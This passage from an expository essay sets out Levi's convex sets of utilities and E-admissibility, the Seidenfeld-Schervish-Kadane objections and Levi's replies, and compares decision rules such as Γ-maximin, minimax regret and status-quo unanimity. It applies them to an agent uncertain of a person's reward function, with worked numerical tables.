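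The obvious remedy is to describe consequences in enough detail. Levi's account requires them to include whatever the agent cares about, which presumably covers whether the ticket pays. However, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi denies that there is a finest description that agents could always use. In his reply to Leeds, *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999), he traces their disagreement to how far belief and value can be separated. The tickets suggest that they cannot be fully separated for some consequences. A reward function that values money, for example, depends partly on beliefs about what the money will buy. Pairing it with other beliefs can permit options that the agent has no good reason to take.

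### Changing the scale of a reward function

Convexity also affects whether the agent needs a common scale for its reward functions. Levi defines a value structure, his term for a set of permissible utility functions, as convex and closed under positive affine transformations. If it contains R, it also contains every function obtained by multiplying R by a positive number and adding a constant. The set therefore doesn't depend on the units originally used for R1 and R2.

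To see why this works, multiply R2 by a positive number k and mix it with R1, using a weight v:

v × R1 + (1 − v) × k × R2

Dividing by v + (1 − v) × k leaves the ranking of the options unchanged and gives a mixture on the original scale, w × R1 + (1 − w) × R2, where

w = v / (v + (1 − v) × k)

As v runs from 0 to 1, so does w. If the set contains the whole segment between R1 and R2, rescaling R2 only changes which weight goes with which ranking. The set still contains the same rankings, so the same options are E-admissible. Adding a constant to R2 doesn't change which options are E-admissible either, because it raises every option's value by the same amount under any given mixture.

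If the agent allows only weights from 0.25 to 0.75, rescaling R2 moves the range. The table shows the result when h is worth 0.6 on the original scale.

| R2 multiplied by | Range of w on the original scale | E-admissible with weights from 0.25 to 0.75 | E-admissible with all weights from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | f, g, h | f, g, h |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.50 | g, h | f, g, h |
| 10 | 0.03 to 0.23 | g | f, g, h |

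An agent that cannot compare the units of R1 and R2 can therefore still use E-admissibility if it keeps the whole segment. But it must then leave open that only R1 matters, so it must permit f, which is worth nothing under R2. To exclude such options by limiting the weights, it has to decide how much a unit of one reward function is worth in units of the other.

### Mixing beliefs and mixing rewards

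A mixture of reward functions can be read as a degree of belief about which one is right or as a further candidate, and a mixture of probabilities can be read in two similar ways. Levi discusses an urn from Daniel Ellsberg's work that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Levi's convex set runs from a 2/3 chance of black to a 2/3 chance of yellow. An equal mixture of these extremes gives black a 1/3 chance. One person could reach that number by thinking it equally likely that all 60 are black or that all 60 are yellow, and another by being sure that there are 30 of each.

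These two people should accept the same bets on a single draw. But suppose we extend Levi's example, and they see someone draw a black ball and put it back. The person who thought the 60 balls were all one colour now knows they are black, and gives the next draw a 2/3 chance of being black. The person who was sure there were 30 of each still gives it a 1/3 chance.

The equal mixture of the reward functions R1 and R2 assigns 0.5 to f and g and 0.6 to h. In a single choice, the agent takes h whether the mixture expresses an even chance between R1 and R2 or is itself the agent's reward function. The two interpretations lead to different behavior if the agent can first find out which reward function is right. If the mixture expresses an even chance, the agent expects to choose f under R1 or g under R2 and get 1 either way, so finding out is worth 0.4 more than taking h now. If the mixture is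 the agent's reward function, there is nothing left to find out, and the agent would not give up any reward for the chance to ask. The interpretation therefore affects whether an agent has a reason to defer to someone who knows more.

Levi takes the set to contain the functions that the agent may use. He rejects what he calls the "black box" reading, on which the set lists rival hypotheses about one correct function. Some writers on moral uncertainty disagree. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* defends "metanormativism", the controversial view that uncertainty about morality, like uncertainty about facts, can affect how a person ought to act.

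Levi's argument for convexity depends on how he interprets the set. If the agent knows that either R1 or R2 is correct, a mixture of them is not a third possibility for it to leave open, just as in a factual dispute. The agent can still have a set of probabilities for R1, and that set may be convex, but the argument for convexity must then come from the theory of belief.

An agent trying to learn what a particular person wants usually does have something to find out, namely whether the person's reward function is R1, R2 or a compromise between them. If only R1 and R2 are possible, h is a reasonable choice while the agent is unsure, but it will never be the best option once the agent knows the answer. If the person might give the two concerns equal weight, h could still be the best option once the agent knows.

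## The objections of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and Levi's replies

Levi's argument for mixtures starts from the idea that people who disagree should keep what they agree on and leave the rest open. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, Carnegie Mellon researchers who also wrote with Levi, objected that mixing can destroy something both sides agree on. One of their main examples concerns probabilities alone, and the other concerns probabilities and values together. Neither example is about an agent that is unsure only of its reward function, and much of the dispute disappears for such an agent.

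### Letting the weather choose a treatment

In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane consider three treatment plans for a patient who may have an allergy. T1 succeeds if the patient is not allergic, and T2 succeeds if the patient is. T3 gives the patient T2 if it is sunny and T1 if it is cloudy, and deducts a fee of 0.01 from the result either way. The utilities are not in doubt.

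| Treatment | Allergic, sunny | Allergic, cloudy | Not allergic, sunny | Not allergic, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Two medical experts disagree about the allergy and the weather. Expert 1 puts the chance of an allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sun at 0.2. Expert 2 puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the allergy and the weather are independent, so each multiplies their two probabilities to get the chance of "allergic and sunny".

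| Distribution | Allergic, sunny | Allergic, cloudy | Not allergic, sunny | Not allergic, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Expert 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Equal mixture | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

These give the following expected utilities.

| Distribution | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
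| Equal mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If the set contains only the two experts' distributions, E-admissibility permits T1 and T2 but not T3. Adding their mixtures to the set makes T3 permissible too. T3 is worth 0.55 under every mixture, while T1 and T2 range from 0.4 to 0.6, so T3 is best whenever Expert 1's weight is between 0.25 and 0.75.

The mixtures also lose the independence that both experts accepted. Under the equal mixture, the chance of an allergy is 0.5, but it rises to 0.56 if the day is sunny. Allergy and sun are positively correlated in every mixture that gives some weight to both experts, because the expert who thinks an allergy is likelier also thinks sun is likelier. Seidenfeld and colleagues take this as a reason not to require convexity. Both experts reject T3, and it seems wrong to pay for a medically irrelevant fact and use it to decide a medical question.

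T3 is a better option than this suggests, though. Each expert prefers it to the other's treatment and to a free coin toss between T1 and T2, which both would value at 0.5. This is because Expert 1 expects cloud, and so expects T3 to deliver T1, while Expert 2 expects sun, and so expects it to deliver T2. No lottery over T1 and T2 is better than T3 according to both experts, because it would have to give T1 a chance above 0.75 to be worth more than 0.55 to Expert 1, and a chance below 0.25 to be worth more than 0.55 to Expert 2. An agent that leaves out the mixtures therefore rejects T3 even though no alternative is better according to both experts.

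Whether the correlation is a mistake depends on what the set represents. If you think one of the two experts is right but don't know which, a sunny day is evidence for Expert 2, who thought sun four times as likely as Expert 1 did. It is then sensible to give up a little to let the choice depend on the weather. But Levi can't defend T3 this way, because he denied that the members of the set are rival hypotheses about one correct distribution. On his reading, the equal mixture is a further opinion, according to which allergies and sunshine are positively correlated, and neither expert has offered any reason to hold it.

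Levi's reply to Luce helps his case more. He says that an agent with indeterminate probabilities can judge only whether one event is relevant to another. Across the convex set, the chance of an allergy runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the range is the same after a sunny day as after a cloudy one (a calculation that is not in the paper). So for the set as a whole, the weather is irrelevant to the allergy, as both experts think.

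T3 is nonetheless permissible as a plan fixed in advance. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the problem changes if the doctor can pay 0.01 to learn the weather and then choose a treatment again. Under the rules they favour for sequences of choices, which they believe Levi favours too, paying is not permissible, whether or not the set is convex.

### A theory that does not require convexity

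Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the idea behind E-admissibility but drop the requirement on the shape of the set. A choice function takes a menu and returns the admissible options. They call it **coherent** if there is a set of pairs of probability distributions and utility functions such that an option is admissible exactly when it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair. Levi's rule is the special case in which the set contains every pairing of a probability from one convex set with a utility from another convex set.

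Adding mixtures doesn't change a choice between two options, but it can change choices from larger menus. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, when utilities are fixed, any two different sets of probabilities, convex or not, lead to different choices from some finite menu.

The proof constructs a menu that tests whether a particular distribution p is in the set. Take the case where p gives every state some probability, and call the smallest of those probabilities m. One option on the menu is worth m for certain. For each state j there is also an option worth m/p(j) if that state occurs and 0 otherwise. Under p, all of these have the same expected value:

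p(j) × m/p(j) = m

So if p is in the set, every option on the menu is admissible. If p is not in the set, the agent must reject the certain option, because every other distribution gives at least one state a higher probability than p does, and the option that pays in that state is then worth more than m.

In the running example, the menu that tests for equal weights contains f, g and h, with h worth 0.5. The agent may choose h only if w = 0.5 is in its set. An agent has little reason to care about the exact tie this menu relies on, but mixtures also matter without ties, as when h was worth 0.6.

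The theorem therefore shows that convexity is not a harmless simplification, since an observer could in principle detect the missing mixtures from the agent's choices. It doesn't establish whether the agent should leave them out.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also give axioms for coherent choice. A few resemble those in Bradley's list, but they apply to whole sets of options and exclude different decision rules.

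| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Adding options | A rejected option stays rejected when the menu grows |
| Removing options | A rejected option stays rejected when other rejected options leave the menu |
| Independence | If one group of options loses to another, it still loses after every option in both groups is mixed with the same further option in the same proportion, and the reverse also holds |
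| Mixing | An option that the agent rejects when all lotteries are available is also rejected without them |
| Continuity | Suppose one sequence of menus loses to another at every step. If the limit of the winning sequence loses to some third menu, so does the limit of the losing one. A matching condition covers a third menu that loses to the limit of the losing sequence |
| Dominance | A rejected option stays rejected when another option improves in some states and worsens in none, or when an option that is weakly dominated by another on the menu drops out |

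Maximality violates the mixing axiom, and Γ-maximin violates independence. In the running example, with h worth 0.4, Γ-maximin prefers h to f because f guarantees only 0.25. Replacing each option with an even lottery between it and g reverses the preference, because the lottery over f and g guarantees 0.5, while the lottery over h and g guarantees only 0.325.

Convexity is not part of any of the axioms, and every coherent choice function satisfies them, whatever the shape of its set. Conversely, if an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, some set of pairs represents them, though the value of a prize may have to vary a little from state to state. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an extra condition that removes this variation. Convexity is therefore an additional requirement, and Levi had to argue for it separately.

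### Dick and Jane

In *Hard Choices*, Levi defended his cross-product rule by arguing that a consensus should preserve the preferences all parties share, a requirement economists call the Pareto principle. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish replied in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989) that this principle counts against him.

In their example, Dick and Jane evaluate options whose results depend on whether an event E occurs. Both value the best prize at 1 and the worst at 0, but they disagree about the probability of E and the value of a middling prize, r. Dick gives E a probability of 0.1 and r a value of 0.1, while Jane gives E a probability of 0.3 and r a value of 0.4.

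The two options below are constructed to fit these numbers and do not come from the 1989 paper. Option X gives r if E occurs, and a 4% chance of the best prize if it doesn't. Option Y gives a 20% chance of r in either case, plus a 21% chance of the best prize if E occurs. Otherwise the person gets the worst prize. If p is the probability of E and u is the value of r, then

X = p × u + 0.04 × (1 − p)

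Y = 0.2 × u + 0.21 × p

| Beliefs | Values | p | u | X | Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick's | Dick's | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.041 | X |
| Jane's | Jane's | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.148 | 0.143 | X |
| Average | Average | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.092 | Y |
| Dick's | Jane's | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.076 | 0.101 | Y |
| Jane's | Dick's | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.083 | Y |

Dick and Jane both prefer X. An agent with the average of their beliefs and the average of their values prefers Y. We can see why by rearranging the difference:

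X − Y = (p − 0.2) × (u − 0.25) − 0.01

On a graph of p against u, the points where X and Y tie form a hyperbola centred at (0.2, 0.25), halfway between Dick and Jane. Dick is below the centre on both axes and Jane is above it on both, so the product of the two brackets is 0.015 for each of them. They lie beyond opposite branches of the curve, where X is better. The averaged agent is at the centre, between the branches, where the product is 0 and Y is better.

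A different average would not help because, by the 1989 theorem, the only pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function that respect every strict preference Dick and Jane share are Dick's own and Jane's own. The theorem assumes that their probabilities and their utilities both differ, that they rank some two prizes the same way, and that they can compare options giving any lottery over prizes in each state. It also assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever state occurs.

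The reason is already present in Levi's argument for convexity. To preserve all shared preferences, including those about lotteries, a third person's expected values have to be a weighted average of Dick's and Jane's. Consider a ticket that gives r if E occurs and the worst prize otherwise. It is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to Dick and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to Jane, so someone halfway between them must value it at 0.065. The same person must also give E a probability of 0.2 and r a value of 0.25, which makes the ticket worth 0.05. Nobody can do both. If Dick's weight is v, the gap between the two figures is

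v × (1 − v) × (difference in p) × (difference in u)

and this is zero only if one of them gets all the weight, or they agree about E, or they agree about r.

A possible escape is to let the value of r depend on whether E occurs. The halfway agent could value r at 0.325 if E occurs and at about 0.23 if it doesn't, which would give the ticket its required value of 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.065. The three authors examined this escape in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991). Simply dropping the assumption of fixed values produces a continuum of compromises, but a person's preferences then reveal very little about their probabilities and utilities. If there is a way to identify those probabilities and utilities, the impossibility returns. Hild (2001) notes in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* that the impossibility can be less severe with three or more people, because their probabilities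 can then be related without being identical.

Levi's rule doesn't require a single compromise, but when X and Y are the only options, it still permits Y, which Dick and Jane would each reject. It permits Y because Y is best for the averaged pair and for both of the pairs that combine one person's beliefs with the other's values. Those two mixed pairs are enough to make Y permissible, so Y would still be permitted if Levi kept the cross-product rule and gave up convexity. A coherent choice function that used only Dick's pair and Jane's pair would forbid Y. Y isn't a hedge either, since its lowest value across Levi's set is 0.041, compared with 0.046 for X.

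### Changing what counts as agreement

Levi replied in 1990. The reprinted version, *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (Levi 1997), begins with the cases on which the two sides agree. If Dick and Jane have the same probabilities and differ only in their utilities, the utility functions that preserve their shared preferences are the weighted averages of Dick's and Jane's, apart from changes of unit and zero point. If they differ only in their probabilities, the probability functions that preserve their shared preferences are likewise the weighted averages of theirs. Unanimity supports convexity in both cases, and the two sides disagree only when probabilities and utilities both differ.

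For those cases Levi proposed a kind of consensus he called robust. As Hild explains it, the group considers both its members' actual evaluations and their "empathetic" ones, which each member would make by combining their own utilities with someone else's probabilities, or the reverse. Dick and Jane both prefer X, but either would switch to Y after adopting the other's beliefs, so their agreement about X is not robust and a consensus doesn't have to preserve it.

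This does remove the conflict with convexity, as a short calculation shows. If we hold p fixed, the advantage of X over Y at an intermediate u is a weighted average of its advantages at Dick's u and Jane's u. The same goes for p if we hold u fixed. An option that is better under all four pairings is therefore better under every combination of intermediate beliefs and intermediate values. For the averaged agent, the advantage of X is the average of the four advantages in the table:

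(0.005 + 0.005 − 0.025 − 0.025) / 4 = −0.01

So Levi's convex sets never overturn a robust agreement. The remaining question is why other agreements should not count.

We can adapt Hild's example of directors deciding whether to build a factory in Europe to show Levi's side. One director is 90% sure the euro will rise and wants the factory only if it does. The other is 90% sure it will not rise and wants the factory only if it doesn't. Each assigns the factory a value of 1 if their condition holds and 0 if it fails, and assigns 0.5 to not building. Both vote to build, since each expects 0.9 from it. But they share no reason for building, and if they pooled their evidence and settled whether the euro will rise, one of them would change sides.

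Economists call this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) criticises the Pareto principle for treating such agreements like those in which people also share their reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses a counterpart of the principle to derive a severe impossibility result for people who leave some options unranked, and argues that spurious unanimity is again the cause. Levi seems to be right that not every shared preference deserves protection.

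Hild objects that Levi's remedy makes the group's choice depend on how much detail the model includes. Suppose the directors' model first lists only two consequences, owning the factory and not owning it. Each director gives owning it a value of 0.9, beliefs about the euro play no part, and all four pairings favour building. If the model also includes the exchange rate, combining the first director's beliefs with the second director's values makes the factory worth 0.1. Not building then becomes permissible, even though neither director has changed their mind about anything.

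More generally, Hild proves that a robust rule can be stable under such refinements only if it ignores the swapped pairings, and then it is no longer robust in Levi's sense. Under further conditions, such as Pareto optimality, the group's choice can keep reversing forever as the model becomes more detailed. This makes Leeds's complaint about the description of consequences harder to answer. One can't just ask for the right description, because on Hild's account what counts as a utility at one level of detail is a compound of beliefs and utilities at the next. Levi also denied that there is a finest description.

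Using only the members' actual evaluations avoids the instability, but the Dick and Jane theorem then poses a problem if the group must adopt a single probability distribution and a single utility function. A group can avoid both problems by keeping the two original probability-utility pairs and never forming a compromise between them, but it must then reject compromise options that every member finds almost as good as their own favourite.

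In 1999 Levi answered Leeds and the 1989 paper together. He took both disagreements to be about how far full belief (what a person takes for granted), judgements of probability and judgements of value can be separated. This diagnosis seems right. If Dick's beliefs and values are separate commitments, someone who doubts both has no reason to insist that his probabilities go only with his utilities. If they are not separate, Dick's probabilities and utilities form a single point of view, and nobody holds the swapped pairs.

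Levi applied lessons from two people to one person because of his general view about agency. He opens *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982) by criticising the reluctance to accept groups as agents, and remarks that even economists with no sympathy for group minds treat families as consumers that maximise. His later work on consensus doesn't take the Dick and Jane problem any further. In his 2006 example, George and Tony share their values and differ only in their probabilities, so his critics' theorem doesn't apply.

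### When only the reward function is uncertain

The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and is unsure only of its reward function. If Dick and Jane both gave E a probability of 0.1, the difference between X and Y would be 0.015 − 0.1 × u. This is a straight line in u, so a reward function between theirs could not reverse a preference they shared. There would also be no swapped pairs, because both would have the same beliefs.

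*Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* studies groups whose members may each have several utility functions, so each option has a range of values for each member. If suitable versions of the Pareto principle and the independence of irrelevant alternatives hold, the group's range depends only on the members' ranges. This aggregation is more complicated than taking a weighted average, but it does not lead to an impossibility result like the one for Dick and Jane.

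The objection can return if the reward functions contain hidden beliefs. If an assistant asked the two directors how much they valued owning the factory, both would answer 0.9, and it would record no disagreement. Reward functions inferred from different people's choices can have the same problem, unless they are defined over outcomes detailed enough to separate what people want from what they expect.

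The treatment example depends on independence between events, which reward functions don't describe, but it has a looser counterpart. In an invented case, an agent is booking a holiday for someone who may have either of two reward functions. Under R1, the seaside is better than the mountains by 2 points in summer and 1 point in winter. Under R2, the mountains are better by 1 point in summer and 2 points in winter. According to both functions, the season doesn't affect which destination is better. According to their equal mixture it does, since the seaside is better by half a point in summer and the mountains by half a point in winter. The mixture loses a shared judgement here too, but the result looks like a fair compromise, because in each season it favours the destination with the larger advantage. This is much less troubling than paying for an irrelevant weather report.

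The theorem that different sets produce different choices applies to reward functions under the same conditions as De Bock's results. The reward functions must share a common scale, and there must be options with every combination of scores. An agent that can't compare the units of R1 and R2 can still use E-admissibility, either with those two functions alone or with the whole segment between them.

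The two experts can be read as two reward functions on a common scale. T1 then scores 0.6 under R1 and 0.4 under R2, T2 scores the reverse, and T3 scores 0.55 under both. Dropping convexity leaves out the mixtures of R1 and R2, which makes the agent more cautious only in the sense that it has fewer permitted options. It loses T3, the hedge. Whichever treatment it now takes, it risks scoring 0.4, when T3 would have guaranteed 0.55. If the agent is already doing T3, so that T3 is its default, leaving out the mixtures also forces it to stop.

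With the mixtures included, whether the agent takes T3 depends on how it chooses among the permitted options. An agent that applies a worst-case test to the whole menu selects T3 with or without the mixtures. An agent that applies the test only to the E-admissible options selects T3 if the set is convex, but not if the set contains just R1 and R2, because T3 is then not E-admissible.

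## Choosing among the options that survive

When h is worth 0.6 and the reward set is convex, E-admissibility permits f, g and h, but the agent can take only one. It could pick arbitrarily, compare worst cases, or keep its default unless every reward function favours leaving it. The table shows what the agent chooses under several such rules in the running example, with w anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Schervish and colleagues compared Γ-maximin with E-admissibility and maximality when h is worth 0.4. The other rules and values of h are additions to their example.

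| Rule | h worth 0.2 | h worth 0.4 | h worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any E-admissible option | f or g | f or g | f, g or h |
| Levi: best worst case among E-admissible options | f or g | f or g | h |
| Γ-maximin: best worst case on the whole menu | f or g | h | h |
| Minimax regret: smallest possible shortfall from the best option | f or g | h | h |
| Keep the default unless every function favours leaving, when the default is f | f | f | f |
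| The same rule, when the default is worth 0.3 | default | h | h |
| Average the reward functions with equal weights | f or g | f or g | h |

Γ-maximin and minimax regret choose the hedge when it is worth more than 0.25, the least that f or g can be worth. Levi's rule and the averaging agent choose it only if it is worth at least 0.5. In this example, Levi's rule is therefore no more cautious than equal-weight averaging, even though it uses a set of reward functions and compares worst cases.

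### Picking and Levi's security test

If all the permitted options are equally acceptable, an agent can take the first on the list, which adds no caution. For example, it could pick f and accept a worst case of 0.25 even when h would guarantee 0.6.

Picking at random has the same weakness as the earlier coin toss between f and g. If h is worth 0.6, choosing f, g or h with equal probability has an expected value of about 0.53 at every w. This holds only before the draw, because the agent may then end up with f or g, whose value depends on w.

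Levi's security test replaces the arbitrary pick with a comparison of worst cases, measured here by the lowest expected value across the set. The test selects h when h scores 0.6. When h scores 0.4, it still has the best worst case, but E-admissibility has already ruled it out. Measuring security by the worst score under R1 or R2 alone would give the same results, because f and g would both fall to 0 and still tie.

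Levi's rule doesn't always agree with averaging. Suppose h is worth 0.4 and g is unavailable. Then h is best whenever w is below 0.4, so it is E-admissible, and Levi's agent chooses it over f by the security test. The averaging agent chooses f, which it values at 0.5. If g becomes available again, h is no longer best at any w, so Levi's agent is left with f and g, and its worst case falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

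A follower of Levi can reply that security was only meant to decide between options when expected value doesn't settle the choice. At 0.4, every reward function the agent is prepared to use ranks some other option above h. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule makes agents more cautious, since h, the safest option, is ruled out before the security test is applied.

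### Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin compares all the available options by their worst cases. Troffaes describes it as a game against nature, in which nature picks the member of the set that is worst for whatever the agent chooses. In his example with six coin bets, Γ-maximin selects the bet that pays 2.35 on either side, which is not E-admissible. Levi's rule would select the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, which has an expected value between 2.28 and 2.70. Compared with that bet, Γ-maximin's choice raises the worst-case expected value by 0.07 but lowers the best-case expected value by 0.35.

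Γ-maximin can make a worse trade than this. If h is worth 0.26 in the running example, the rule chooses h to gain 0.01 in the worst case, even though at every w either f or g is worth at least 0.24 more than h. Troffaes thinks the rule seems appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution. Few people are interested only in that, so an agent acting for someone else would need a reason to think that person is.

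Γ-maximin also violates the independence axiom. In the earlier comparison, it ranks h at 0.4 above f, but mixing each option with g at even odds reverses the ranking. If a coin flip decides whether the agent receives g or chooses between f and h, the rule recommends, before the flip, planning to take f. Once the flip has ruled out g, it recommends h.

Defenders can answer that g does well exactly where f does badly, so a lottery containing both protects the agent in a way that neither option does alone. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who gave Γ-maximin its best-known axioms in 1989, required independence only for mixtures with options of constant value, which offer no such protection. In the running example, mixing the same constant option into f and h never reverses the preference for h.

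This reply is harder to use with reward functions. One utility function is enough to identify a constant option, which has the same value in every state of the world. But whether an option has the same value under R1 and R2 depends on how each reward function is scaled.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a reward function is the gap between its value and the value of the best available option under that function. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret across the set is smallest. In the running example, f's largest regret is 0.5, at w = 0.25, where g is worth 0.75 and f is worth 0.25. By symmetry, g's largest regret is also 0.5. The largest regret for h is 0.75 minus its value, or 0.35 when h is worth 0.4.

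The rule addresses the complaint that Γ-maximin ignores what the agent gives up. In Troffaes's example, however, it selects the constant bet, as Γ-maximin does. That bet's largest regret is 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the bet that Levi's rule selects. Troffaes's paper does not include this calculation.

Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, prove that the single option that minimax regret selects is always maximal. For a closed set, if y beats x under every member, then x has more regret than y under every member. The largest regret of x is therefore also larger, so minimax regret does not select x. The same argument holds whether the members are probabilities or reward functions. The selected option need not be E-admissible, and h at 0.4 is an example.

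Nakharutai and colleagues also wanted a rule that returns a shortlist of limited length, for people who would like several options but cannot inspect dozens. They measure a shortlist's regret only against options left off it, so a shortlist of two can omit the safest option, even when that option is the best single choice. In their example with three states, the best single choice is worth 5, 4 or 3, depending on the state. The best pair is an option worth 6, 3 or 1 and another worth 2, 7 or 4. Across their set of probabilities, the best single choice guarantees an expected value of 4, and neither member of the pair guarantees more than 3 (these guarantees are not in the paper).

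Another drawback of regret is that it depends on the other available options. In the running example, with h at 0.4, adding g has the opposite effect on regret to the one it has on Levi's rule.

| Rule | Menu of f and h | Menu of f, g and h |
|---|---|---|
| Levi's two steps | h | f or g |
| Γ-maximin | h | h |
| Minimax regret | f | h |
| Equal-weight averaging | f | f or g |

Without g, the largest possible regret is 0.15 for f and 0.35 for h. Adding g raises f's largest possible regret to 0.5 and leaves h's at 0.35.

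Economists usually object that g should not affect the choice between f and h if the agent isn't going to take g. Nehring (2009) rejects this demand for consistency in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. He argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on the context of choice, and that aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational" result of forcing choices to be consistent. This is a good defence of letting choices depend on the menu, but it helps less in predicting how cautious an agent will be, since minimax regret switches from a gamble to a hedge when another gamble is added to the menu.

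### Units and zero points

With one known utility function, the choice under Γ-maximin doesn't depend on the function's scale. Adding a constant raises every option equally in every state, and multiplying by a positive number changes all the differences by the same factor. With a set of reward functions, the choice can depend on scale because each function can be rescaled separately. The table applies two changes to R2 in the running example, with h at 0.4 and the weights on the two functions still running from 0.25 to 0.75. Neither change affects how R2 ranks options or lotteries. None of these calculations comes from a published source.

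| Change to R2 | Γ-maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | h | h |
| Add 1 to every value | f | h |
| Multiply every value by 3 | g | g |

Adding 1 gives option f a score of 1 under both functions, so it is worth 1 at every w. Options g and h can fall to 0.5 and 0.65, so f, which looked like a gamble, is now the safe option. Regret doesn't change, because the constant cancels when one option's value is subtracted from another's. But Levi's security test, which previously resulted in a tie, now selects f.

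Multiplying R2 by 3 affects both Γ-maximin and minimax regret, since the worst cases and the regrets now come mostly from R2. Minimax regret therefore needs the reward functions to share a unit, and Γ-maximin and the security test need them to share a zero point as well. Without these, an agent may look cautious or reckless depending on the convention used to set units and zero points.

One remedy is to score the default at zero under every reward function, which removes the arbitrary zero point and makes each option's value its gain over the default. If the set also contains R1, R2 and every mixture of them, the units do not affect whether some option has a positive worst-case gain, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. When several options have a positive worst-case gain, the units still affect which option's is largest.

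Another remedy is to rescale each reward function so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. R1 and R2 are already scaled this way in the running example. But the scale then depends on which options are available, so adding a terrible option can change the choice between two good ones, even under Γ-maximin.

### Leaving the default only by unanimity

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution they consider reasonable. He called this Knightian decision theory, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. With reward functions, the equivalent rule is to keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every function in the set. This avoids part of the scaling problem because the rule compares two options under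 one function at a time. Only limits on the weights, such as 0.25 to 0.75, still require a common unit.

The rule doesn't always narrow the choice to one option. If the default is worth 0 and h is worth 0.4, then f, g and h are all better than the default under every function, and the agent needs another way to choose among them. In other cases the rule favors the default too strongly. An agent with f as its default refuses h at 0.4 and still refuses it at 0.6, because f can be worth 0.75.

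Adding a reward function to the set can only worsen this paralysis, because leaving the default must then be better under one more function. If the set contains both a reward function and its exact opposite, the agent can never leave. Under E-admissibility, by contrast, the same increase in uncertainty permits more options.

A lot also depends on what counts as the default. In the earlier online shop example, one reward function was based on money and the other on following the returns policy.

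| Default | Refund | Refuse | Inspect | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Worse on money, equal on policy | – | Worse on money, better on policy | Refuses |
| Inspect | Worse on both | Better on money, worse on policy | – | Inspects |
| Refund | – | Better on money, equal on policy | Better on both | Inspects |

Two shops with identical beliefs and reward functions will act differently if one has always refused and the other has always inspected, because each carries on as before. It also isn't obvious that refusing should count as "doing nothing", since it leaves the customer without the money. Similarly, a machine halfway through a task has at least two possible defaults, stopping and continuing, and stopping may be the more disruptive.

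Defenders of the rule can fairly answer the objection that it paralyzes the agent. When the agent stays with the default, no alternative beats it under every reward function, so the default is maximal. By that standard, staying is at least as defensible as switching to any alternative. A default may also have merits the reward functions miss, such as other people having planned around it. But this second argument works only if somebody chose the default or adapted to it, so it doesn't support staying with whatever the agent happened to be doing when its uncertainty began.

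### Simulated bets against a standard Bayesian

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, tested several of these rules by programming players to bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four tosses and may bet on the fifth. A randomly generated price δ between 0 and 1 sets the stakes. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays nothing. A bet on heads is therefore worth making when the chance of heads is above δ.

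Each test consisted of 1,000 games, and the players remembered earlier tosses within a test. The researchers ran 1,000 tests for each setting, with coin biases from 0.1 to 0.9. The benchmark player, Stan, was a standard Bayesian who started with a flat prior over the coin's bias and maximised expected payoff. The other players saw the same tosses but used them to form an interval for the chance of heads. Each then applied a single decision rule to the interval and chose at random if the rule left more than one option, because adding a tie-breaker would have meant testing two rules at once.

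Three players made choices closest to those of someone who knew the coin's bias. One used E-admissibility, and the other two used weighted averages of each option's highest and lowest expected payoffs. These three did as well as Stan when the intervals had a confidence level of 50%. At 95% or 99%, Stan did slightly better unless the coin was fair. The Γ-maximin player's choices were furthest from those of someone who knew the bias, because it abstained so often. The Γ-maximin and interval dominance players had the lowest average payoffs, while the minimax regret player earned about as much as the leaders.

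Radzvilas and colleagues report that the E-admissibility player never had to choose at random, which is puzzling. If the price lies inside the interval, heads is the best bet at one end and tails is the best bet at the other. E-admissibility, as they define it, then permits both bets. It also permits abstaining, which ties with them when the chance of heads equals the price. The player should therefore have had to choose at random in these games, as the interval dominance player did. The program seems to have used some additional test, so its success is weak evidence for E-admissibility.

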